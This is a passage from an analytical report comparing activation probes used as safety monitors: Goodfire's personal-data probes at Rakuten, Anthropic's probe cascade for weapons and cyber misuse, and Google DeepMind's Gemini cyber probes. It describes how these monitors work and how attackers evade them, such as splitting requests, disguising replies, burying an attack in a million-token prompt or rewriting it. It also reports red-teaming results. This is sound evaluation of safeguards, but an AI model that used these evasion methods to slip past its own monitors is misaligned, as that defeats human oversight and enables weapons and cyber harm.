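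That Japanese SAE also had 32 times as many features as activations, and its probe still beat the raw-activation probe. So the advantage doesn't require a small SAE, at least on familiar data. SAE size could still matter when a probe moves from familiar data to real messages, which this experiment did not cover.

Goodfire then tested whether SAE probes perform better when some labels are wrong. It changed between 1% and 50% of the personal data labels to the wrong type, for example by marking part of a phone number as an address. SAE probes generally did better at every level of error, including in English. But none of these errors marked personal data as harmless or harmless text as personal data. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of missed items, which are likely in real labelling and more damaging.

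By February 2026, Goodfire was describing the Rakuten result as an exception. Myra Deng, its head of product, told Latent Space that the company had first tried SAE probes for many detection tasks, including hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, and that probes on raw activations had often done better. She thought SAE features had helped at Rakuten because the data was noisy, and said they had not helped where the data was good. Goodfire has good reason to promote SAEs, so her account is more convincing than another favourable result would be.

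### What Rakuten has said

Goodfire's statement that Rakuten deployed the SAE probes has some backing from Rakuten, because Rakuten's Yusuke Kaji is listed as an author of the research post. OpenAI's *Rakuten fixes issues twice as fast with Codex* (2026), a customer story about a coding tool, identifies him as the company's general manager of AI for business.

Deng's interview is the best evidence that the system was still running in 2026. She said that Goodfire had deployed it with Rakuten "a few months ago" and that it was checking all of Rakuten's user queries every day. Neither company has published results from daily use, such as how many messages the detector changes or how often it removes something it should have left. The 44 million users in the customer story's title are the monthly users of all Rakuten's services in Japan, and the story does not give the number who write to the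 AI agents.

Rakuten's public documents describe a personal-data filter without mentioning SAEs or Goodfire. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published in April 2025, Rakuten says it develops and applies guardrails to remove personal data from the inputs and outputs of generative models. Rakuten answered "N/A" to a question about its research on safety, interpretability and several related subjects. That answer is weak evidence about its interpretability research, because the question also covered security, which Rakuten clearly works on.

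Two Rakuten managers gave a more detailed account to a government panel on AI security in October 2025, less than two weeks before Goodfire's research post. Their slides, *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* (Saito and Hirate, 2025), show a guardrail that masks names, email addresses and phone numbers in the AI assistant of Rakuten's mobile network. The slides cite a Japanese patent on the masking method. The patent's application number dates from 2023, before the work with Goodfire began.

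When a panel member asked whether the guardrail was open-source or built in-house, Saito replied that Rakuten had developed it itself, according to the minutes from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *AI セキュリティ分科会（第 3 回）議事要旨* (2025). He added that Rakuten's teams could choose among several tools, including products from well-known cloud companies, and combine them.

This is consistent with Goodfire's account. Rakuten may well use one filter in its mobile assistant and another on its agent platform, or Saito may have counted a joint project as in-house work. But it means Rakuten had at least one other way to mask personal data at about the time it deployed the SAE probes, so "Rakuten's guardrail" does not necessarily refer to those probes.

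Saito also said that an overly strict filter makes a service less useful, a drawback that Goodfire's emphasis on recall leaves out. For example, a banned keyword can be part of a place name that a customer needs to type to book a trip. Rakuten therefore adjusts its guardrails for each service and tests them by hand. Similarly, when a customer asks for a parcel to go to a new address, an address detector may remove text that the agent needs.

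No outside group has published a test of the Rakuten detector, so the comparison between SAE probes and the alternatives rests on Goodfire's account.

### Other personal-data detectors

Rakuten could also have downloaded a ready-made detector when it chose the SAE probes in 2025. Microsoft's Presidio, a free toolkit, combines patterns for things like card numbers with a model that recognises names. GLiNER, a small open model, searches text for any type of item the user lists in plain words.

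By 2026, OpenAI had also released Privacy Filter, an open model built to detect personal data. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them on each token (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). That comes to about 100 million operations per token, fewer than the SAE step alone needs in Goodfire's pipeline. OpenAI converted it from a model that reads only from left to right into one that uses the text on both sides of each token. It covers eight categories, including account numbers and passwords, which Goodfire's four categories leave out.

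Uppala, working independently of OpenAI, tested Privacy Filter on 32 datasets. These are some of the F1 scores in English, with no training on the data in question:

| Test data | Privacy Filter | GLiNER | Presidio | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General synthetic messages | 0.855 | 0.577 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Customer support | 0.596 | 0.349 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Medical questions | 0.464 | 0.498 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
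| Legal questions | 0.453 | 0.502 | 0.285 | 0.587 |

The same detector scores from 0.45 to 0.86 depending on the data, so Goodfire's 96% can't be ranked against these figures. On customer support data, the closest to Rakuten's case, Privacy Filter found 84% of the personal data, but fewer than half of its flags were correct.

Uppala's results also support fine-tuning. He trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on customer-support messages in French, German and Spanish. With only 100 labelled examples in each language, it outscored Privacy Filter, by 0.83 to 0.60 in German. The true gap is probably smaller, because he required Privacy Filter to get the boundaries of each item exactly right but gave XLM-RoBERTa credit for any overlap.

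Smaller developers have also released detectors. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) present a model with 0.3 billion parameters that recognises 42 types of personal data. They trained it on only 4,910 synthetic texts. They report that it beat Privacy Filter and three other detectors on the dataset of medical and legal questions that Uppala used, though, like Goodfire, they were testing their own product.

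The main uncertainty for a company in Rakuten's position is how well detection works in Japanese. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may do worse on text outside the Latin alphabet. Uppala did not test Japanese. Privacy Filter's F1 on Chinese was 0.14, but that test required finding any person's name in encyclopedia-style text, and its F1 on the same task in English was only 0.40. *Meddies-PII* (2026) reports that its detector for medical records beat Privacy Filter in all twelve languages of one test collection, but identifies Japanese and Korean as languages that need more work.

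A company starting the same project now could fine-tune Privacy Filter or a small multilingual model on synthetic messages in both languages, then test it on real ones. If the model failed in Japanese, the company would have a reason to try SAE probes on a sidecar.

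## Screening Claude's conversations for weapons-related misuse

People who want an AI model's help with a chemical or biological weapon have reason to disguise their requests, unlike Rakuten's customers, who have no reason to disguise their phone numbers. They can also keep rewording a request until it works. A company that screens for them needs a detector that withstands deliberate attempts to evade it and rarely interrupts the far larger number of people with ordinary chemistry questions.

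Anthropic's detector for its Claude models is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. A linear probe scores Claude's activations in every conversation, and a separate classifier checks the few that score as suspicious. The system is named after its "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with, which language models use to write the training examples. These rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

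### Reading both sides of a conversation

Anthropic's original 2025 design used one classifier for the user's messages and another for Claude's replies. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into several harmless-looking pieces, or by having Claude disguise its reply so that it made sense only when read with the question. Disguises like these tend to make Claude's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science, one cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find a disguise that harms Claude's answers less.

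They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks each reply together with the message that prompted it. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, then found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate. But the new classifier used 50% more compute because a larger model processed every reply.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by putting a smaller language model in front of the exchange classifier, which then read only what the smaller model flagged. They built the final system, the probe cascade, by replacing the smaller model in this two-model cascade with a probe.

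### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a student asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 why a certain pesticide is poisonous to people. As Claude writes its answer, the probe computes a score at each token from the activations of all the model's layers. The system keeps a running average of these scores:

sₜ = β·sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·zₜ

Here zₜ is the probe's score at the current token, sₜ₋₁ is the average so far, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. The system needs to store only one number per conversation.

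If the average stays below a threshold, Claude finishes its answer and no other model reads the conversation. If it rises above the threshold, the system sends the conversation to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

These z's are logits, the inputs to the sigmoid function. Suppose the word "poisonous" and the chemistry around it give the probe a logit of 2.0 (a score of 0.88). The classifier classifies the exchange as a textbook question, with a logit of −4.0 (a score of 0.02). The combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 (a score of 0.33). With a cut-off of 0.5, the student gets the full answer. If the classifier had also rated the exchange as suspicious, with a logit of 3.0, the combined logit would be 2.45 (a score of 0.92), and the system would stop the reply.

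Combining logits gives more influence to a classifier whose score is close to 0 or 1. If the system had averaged the scores of 0.88 and 0.02 with the same weights it used for the logits, the result would have been 0.49, and the student would only just have got an answer.

The classifier only checks conversations that the probe sends to it, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. The probe's threshold for sending conversations on therefore has to be low. Anthropic can use a low threshold because a false alarm only adds some computation, and the user doesn't notice it.

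### Training a probe on whole conversations

Each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token, and the labels don't show where in a harmful conversation the harm begins. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary probe training to deal with this.

They first averaged the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

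Averaging keeps one stray token from getting a whole conversation flagged. If one token scores 20 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is (20 − 30) / 16, or about −0.6, which is still on the harmless side. Sixteen tokens in a row at 3 give an average of 3. Windows shorter or much longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through. The running average in the live system serves the same purpose with less storage, although Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with it.

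They also changed how much each position in the conversation counts towards the training penalty:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for a wrong score. For a score p, it is −ln p if the label y is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if the label is harmless. The sum in the weight wₜ runs over all positions s in the conversation, so the weights add up to 1. The positions with the highest logits get most of the weight. The constant τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates there.

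Take a conversation with three positions whose averaged logits are −3, −1 and 2. It opens harmlessly and becomes suspicious at the end. The weights come to about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95, and the penalties are:

| Label of the conversation | Penalty if all positions count equally | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Harmless | 0.83 | 2.03 |

If the conversation is harmful, the probe was right to give the harmless opening a low score and the harmful end a high one, but equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the low score on the opening. Many harmless conversations begin the same way, so the probe would learn to score such openings near 0.5, neither harmful nor harmless. The softmax weights nearly remove this penalty.

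If the conversation is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the softmax weights more than double the penalty for it. This suits a system that cuts off a reply after a single flag.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Each change alone let fewer attacks through than ordinary training, and the two together worked best. Reading all the layers also worked better than reading only some. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available data did not improve it.

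They also found it faster to recompute activations during training than to save them, because the activations take up so much space. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, one token produces about 188,000 numbers. At two bytes each, a 20,000-token conversation would take up about 7.5 gigabytes. Engineers who recompute the activations can also train many versions of the probe on them at once.

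### Why the probe and the classifier work better together

On the same 7,000 exchanges, averaging the outputs of the probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. It also beat combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller language model, a pairing that costs more to run.

Averaging two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If both have random errors of the same size, with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of one detector. Averaging would remove only 5% of the variance at a hypothetical correlation of 0.9, but 25% at 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of the attacks than between the two language models' rankings.

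This is plausible because the language models take text as input, whereas the probe uses the activations of the model under attack. Low agreement is useful only because the probe is also accurate. Random guesses would agree with the classifier even less, but adding them would make the combination worse.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to report results, which makes every combination look better than it would on new attacks. This overstatement is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

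Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can more easily change what Claude writes than change its internal activations. The 7,000 exchanges can't confirm this, because their writers were not trying to get past this probe.

### What the cascade costs

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Compute is relative to the original design, and the last two columns come from red-teaming:

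| Design | Compute | Production traffic refused or flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe cascade | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Readers can roughly reconstruct the 3.5% figure from other numbers that Cunningham and colleagues give, if they assume that the conversations sent to the larger classifier are of average length.

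Let C be the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on all traffic. In the two-model cascade, the smaller model uses about a third as much and reads everything, while the Haiku classifier reads about 10%:

C/3 + 0.10·C = 0.433·C

The smaller model's share of this is 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Since the whole cascade uses 27.8%, C must be about 64%. In the probe cascade, the probe's own computation is negligible and the Haiku classifier reads about 5.5% of traffic:

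0.055 × 64% ≈ 3.5%

This agrees with the published figure but fits less well with another of their numbers. They report that switching to the newer Haiku classifier cut compute threefold from 150%, which would make C 50% and the total about 2.8%. Rounding or other changes to the system may explain the gap, and the total is tiny either way.

By the same estimate, replacing the two-model cascade with the probe cascade saves about 24 percentage points. About 21 of those come from no longer running the smaller language model on every conversation, and the other 3 from sending fewer conversations to the Haiku classifier.

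Almost all the remaining compute depends on how much traffic the probe sends on. If that share doubled, perhaps because more biologists started using Claude, the compute needed for screening would nearly double too. Test data can be a poor guide to this share. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on their attack data, a cascade of this kind used 100 times less compute than running the Haiku classifier on everything, but the 5.5% measured on real traffic implies a reduction of only about 18 times.

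The 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs. The probe cascade's saving relative to the original pair is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude, but this estimate is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same screening would add a larger percentage on a model that is cheaper to run.

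### How many conversations it flags

Cunningham and colleagues ran the probe cascade on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment that blocked nobody. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 to the Haiku classifier, and the system flagged about 500. Even in a live deployment, more than 99% of the probe's alarms would therefore have had no visible effect on users.

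Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. It calculates that drop from the 0.38% it published for the original design in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues list their own version of that design at 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is about 32%.

The two-model cascade flagged even less, at 0.036% of queries. The probe saved a great deal of compute, but the system that uses it flagged about 40% more queries than the cascade. The comparison is rough because the designs ran at different times, and the figures for the earlier ones come from their first week on production traffic. The higher rate is consistent with the finding that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the Haiku classifier did.

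The 0.05% also includes any harmful queries that the system was right to flag, so it is not strictly a false positive rate. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a million queries would contain 10 such attempts, and the system would flag 500 queries. Even if it caught all 10 attempts, the other 490 flags would be wrong. The real frequency of such attempts is unknown, but they are surely rare, so most of the flagged users were probably harmless.

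Anthropic grants exemptions to scientists whose ordinary work triggers the classifiers. According to its February *Risk Report* (2026), one large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have one each.

### Is the probe cascade harder to break?

The red-teamers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight of their questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues say an attack reveals a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

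They look for broad strategies because Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. On that assumption, a trick that works once is of little use. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have less confidence in its safeguards if one session were enough.

Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the probe cascade in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts. They found five in 569,000 attempts against the two-model cascade, or 0.009 per thousand. Based on the lower rate, Cunningham and colleagues describe the probe cascade as the most robust system they tested.

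One discovery is too few to support that ranking. If the red-teamers had found one more, the probe cascade's rate would have been 0.010, slightly worse than the two-model cascade's.

A short calculation shows how little the counts can settle. Suppose the two systems are equally hard to break. Together they had six vulnerabilities in 767,000 attempts, and 25.8% of those attempts were against the probe cascade. Each vulnerability then had a 25.8% chance of turning up there. The probability that at most one of the six did is:

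0.742⁶ + 6 × 0.258 × 0.742⁵ ≈ 0.17 + 0.35 ≈ 0.51

A result at least this favourable to the probe cascade would therefore occur about half the time even if the two systems were equally robust. The same calculation for the original pair of classifiers, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, gives about 15%, so the counts aren't clear evidence that the probe cascade is more robust than that design either.

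The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats attempts as independent, while one person may submit thousands of them when working on one attack. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 for the two-model cascade and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the probe cascade.

The evidence supports a large cut in compute with no sign of a loss in robustness. But the estimate is uncertain. With a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the probe cascade could be far more robust than the two-model cascade or three times easier to break.

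No red-teamer got all eight answers from the probe cascade at the required level of detail. Nobody did so with the two-model cascade either during its bounty programme, which paid people for successful attacks. Experts working outside the programme later managed it, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Automated attacks have since become a more serious test. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounty programmes for its biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers that had been in production. The automated system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks to months. Results from paid human testers in early 2026 or before are therefore a weak guide to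 what a well-equipped attacker could do now.

### From shadow deployment to live use

The "one month of deployment" in Anthropic's post about the system was the shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", which could describe either live use or the trial. Neither statement shows that the probe was blocking weapons requests when the paper came out.

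The first good evidence of live probes concerns cybersecurity misuse rather than weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was using probes to flag possible misuse in real time. Cyber Security News reports that there were six new probes, all for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic's response "may include" blocking malicious traffic as it happens. The probes were evidently detecting misuse at that point, but it is less clear whether a detection led to an automatic block.

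Anthropic then introduced automatic blocking with Claude Opus 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes similar blocks for other Opus and Sonnet models. Blocking alone doesn't show that a probe is involved, since an ordinary classifier can do it.

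The clearest case is Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a probe that reads Claude's activations on all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The outputs of the probe and the language model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic modelled this arrangement on its weapons classifiers. It trained the cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges and attacks written by automated red-teamers, giving extra weight to long tasks in which Claude works as an agent.

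| Date | Model | Harm | What is known about the probe | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Screens all traffic and contributes to the final score | Shadow |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber misuse | Six probes flag possible misuse | Live detection |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cyber misuse | Screens all traffic and contributes to the decision to block | Live blocking |

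When classifiers flag a conversation with Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's interfaces, so the user usually isn't refused. Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently in all its tests of cyber ability, and that Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. After a false alarm, the user gets a weaker answer, which is easier to accept than no answer.

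Anthropic accepts many more false alarms for cybersecurity than it seems to for weapons. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explained that it blocks a large share of low-risk security work, and some harmless work, to be surer of catching dangerous requests. It also blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, because the classifiers can't tell who has permission. Any detector that reads only the conversation has this limit, since the model's activations may reflect what the user is asking for but can't show whether the user has a contract to do it. Fable 5.1's safeguards set off fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still more than Claude Opus 5's.

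The evidence that probes screen live conversations for chemical and biological weapons is indirect. The February Risk Report confirms that classifiers block such content in real time on Anthropic's more capable models. It adds that Anthropic has repeatedly changed these classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper, and generally runs a dedicated bounty programme before a major change. The probe cascade fits that description, since it is cheaper and went through red-teaming, but the report's account of the classifiers doesn't mention probes. Neither does Anthropic's summary of the biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, which are the same as those on Fable 5. Probes probably now help to screen for these weapons, but the documents establish live use only for cyber misuse.

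Even a good detector protects only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that conversations with Anthropic's contractors went without the biological weapons filters for eleven months, a lapse the company disclosed in August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues had found a smaller version of this problem during red-teaming, when software bugs let through attacks that the classifiers should have stopped. They recommend testing the whole system end to end, since measuring the probe and the classifier alone would not reveal such a gap.

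## Screening Gemini prompts for cyber misuse

Google DeepMind built probes to flag prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. These prompts can resemble legitimate ones, since a request to find the weak point in a login page could come from an attacker or from the developer who has to fix it. Kramár and colleagues developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from one layer halfway through the model. The probes check only the user's prompt, whereas Anthropic's cascade also checks the model's reply.

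According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini is allowed to analyse publicly known exploits and discuss defensive coding. It may also answer general questions about attack techniques if the information is easy to find and the user names no target. It should not give concrete help with an attack. A detector that sees only the prompt therefore has to predict how specific and useful the answer would be.

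To test this, Kramár and colleagues used "hard negatives", harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. One of their examples of an attack is a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, a common way to trick a website into revealing its database. Many textbooks explain this, and under the policy above Gemini might too. Some of the attacks the probes missed may therefore be borderline cases, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results.

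Ordinary coding requests are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. They also share many words with attacks, such as "password", "port", "server" and "script".

### How much a false alarm counts

Kramár and colleagues combine all the errors into one number:

error = (50·F + 5·M + 2·H) / 57

F is the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, M is the share of attacks missed, and H is the false positive rate on hard negatives. Each is an average over several datasets. Each probe's threshold is set to minimise this error on validation data, and the error is then reported on separate test data.

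For the probe they selected for further experiments, F is about 0.97%, M is 16.5% and H is 9.1%:

(50 × 0.97 + 5 × 16.5 + 2 × 9.1) / 57 ≈ 2.6%

A probe with the published score of 2.64% misses about one attack in six, averaged over the five kinds of attack in the test. The score is not the share of prompts that the probe gets wrong.

The formula weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate, but these weights apply to rates, not to individual prompts. Suppose that 100 of every million prompts are attacks. For every million prompts, a one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate then adds about 10,000 false alarms, while a ten-point rise in the missed-attack rate adds 10 missed attacks. The formula treats the two increases as equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, and it would count for more if attacks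 were rarer.

### Why long prompts defeat ordinary probes

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several software projects. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. They then tested the probes on attack requests surrounded by so much code that the prompts came close to the maximum length. The request appeared at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

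The simplest probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt:

f_mean = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is the probe's list of weights. Suppose an attack request is 200 tokens long. Each of its tokens scores 10, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a total above 0. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is:

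(200 × 10 − 999,800 × 1) / 1,000,000 ≈ −0.998

The probe passes the prompt, even though it scored every token of the attack correctly.

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight:

f_attention = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)·(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Here yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to the activations. The list qₕ determines how much weight a token gets, and vₕ determines its score. Each pair of q and v is called a head, and the probe adds up the results of its heads.

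Suppose one head gives each attack token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. With 800 tokens of code, the attack gets 97% of the total weight, and the probe easily catches it. With 999,800 tokens of code, the attack's share falls to 2.9% and the score to −0.68. Training on short prompts does not push the probe to learn the much larger weights it would need for long ones.

| Prompt | Mean | Attention | Highest 10-token window |
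|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack alone, 200 tokens | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attack with 800 tokens of code | 1.2 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Attack with 999,800 tokens of code | −0.998 | −0.68 | 10 |

In the real tests, the mean linear probe missed 99% of long attacks and the standard attention probe missed 88%. The standard attention probe flagged none of the ordinary long prompts, so Kramár and colleagues' results contradict their statement that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

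One way to avoid dilution is to use only the highest score. The MultiMax probe does this for each head:

f_MultiMax = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. A longer prompt gives the probe more chances to make a mistake. If one ordinary token in ten million produced a misleadingly high score, 0.01% of 1,000-token prompts would contain such a token, compared with about 10% of million-token prompts. A version of the probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts.

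The selected probe is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest. For one head:

rₜ = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ), summed over j = t − 9 to t

f_rolling = maxₜ rₜ

A single stray token now has less effect, and the surrounding code can't dilute an attack longer than ten tokens. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, which would mean the probe missed seven.

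These designs add little work while the model runs. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can update its result after each new token by storing only two numbers per head. The rolling-window version also stores the last ten token scores.

The published tests cover short prompts and prompts near the maximum length, but not the lengths in between. A company whose users typically paste in 50,000 tokens would have to run its own test.

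### The cost of training on long prompts

The more direct solution is to include long prompts in the training data. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

Most of the overhead comes from moving data. In a model with 4,096 two-byte activations per layer for each token, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. The full training set would not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so engineers had to write software that kept loading and unloading data.

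The attention probe trained on long prompts had a test error of 2.38%, slightly lower than that of any probe trained on short ones, so the new designs are a cheaper way to get similar results. A team that trains one probe and uses it for months could accept a 22-fold increase in a small training bill, but the increase matters more to a team that wants to compare thousands of designs.

### Probes against prompted Gemini models

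Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with three Gemini models that they prompted to classify the same requests. These are some of the results, with prompts that a language model rewrote to hide an attack in the column "Missed, rewritten":

| Detector | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, rewritten | Test error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
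| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling windows in training, MultiMax in testing | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 23.0% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Rolling windows throughout (selected) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Standard attention | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
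| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Mean linear | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

In the table, the probe that uses rolling windows in training and MultiMax in testing has an error of 2.50%, which is lower than Flash Lite's but higher than those of Flash and Pro. This contradicts Kramár and colleagues' claim in the text that the probe outperforms all the language models. Elsewhere they describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost, which fits the results better. They estimate that the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

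The ranking also depends on the weights in the error formula. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. With the original weight, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. A company might therefore prefer the probe if it cares mainly about false alarms, or Flash if it cares more about missed attacks.

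The probes had an advantage in this comparison because Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each design from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The language models used a fixed prompt. The researchers tried eight other prompts, but none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks.

The mean linear probe may have been poorly trained. In a separate test on an open model, Gemma 2 9B, the same training set-up gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression, also a linear method, scored about 0.95 on the same tasks. Kramár and colleagues explain that they had tuned the set-up for larger probes. Better training might improve the linear probe on short prompts, but averaging would still dilute an attack in a long one.

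Small differences in test error between the top methods mean little, because ordinary long prompts strongly affect the total and the test included only 812 of them. The selected probe flagged 10 of these prompts and Flash flagged 6. That difference of four prompts accounts for about 0.22 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two methods' test errors.

The published error bars are wide and measure different things for different methods. For probes, they show how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions, while for language models they show the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. The limited number of prompts also makes the probe results uncertain, but the probes' error bars do not include this.

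When Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled their training runs, the selected probe outperformed the standard attention probe more than 99% of the time. It outperformed AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, which is about chance. The choice of design mattered much more than the choice among the 100 training runs, so a team should try several designs before doing many repeated runs.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

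The probe and a prompted Gemini model can also form the two-threshold cascade described earlier. Unlike Anthropic's probe, the Gemini probe can flag the clearest attacks without a second check.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They sort the prompts by probe score, then let the probe classify more and more of them, working inward from the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong.

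The best result came from sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. The improvement depends on which 8% the probe passes on. With a random 8%, the expected error would be:

0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% ≈ 2.59%

To beat Flash alone, the cascade has to send Flash many of the cases the probe would get wrong and let the probe decide many that Flash would get wrong. Sending Flash more than a certain share of cases made the results worse.

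It is uncertain whether the cascade beats Flash. Most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best share by looking at the test results. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one setting, but choosing this way still makes the best result look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

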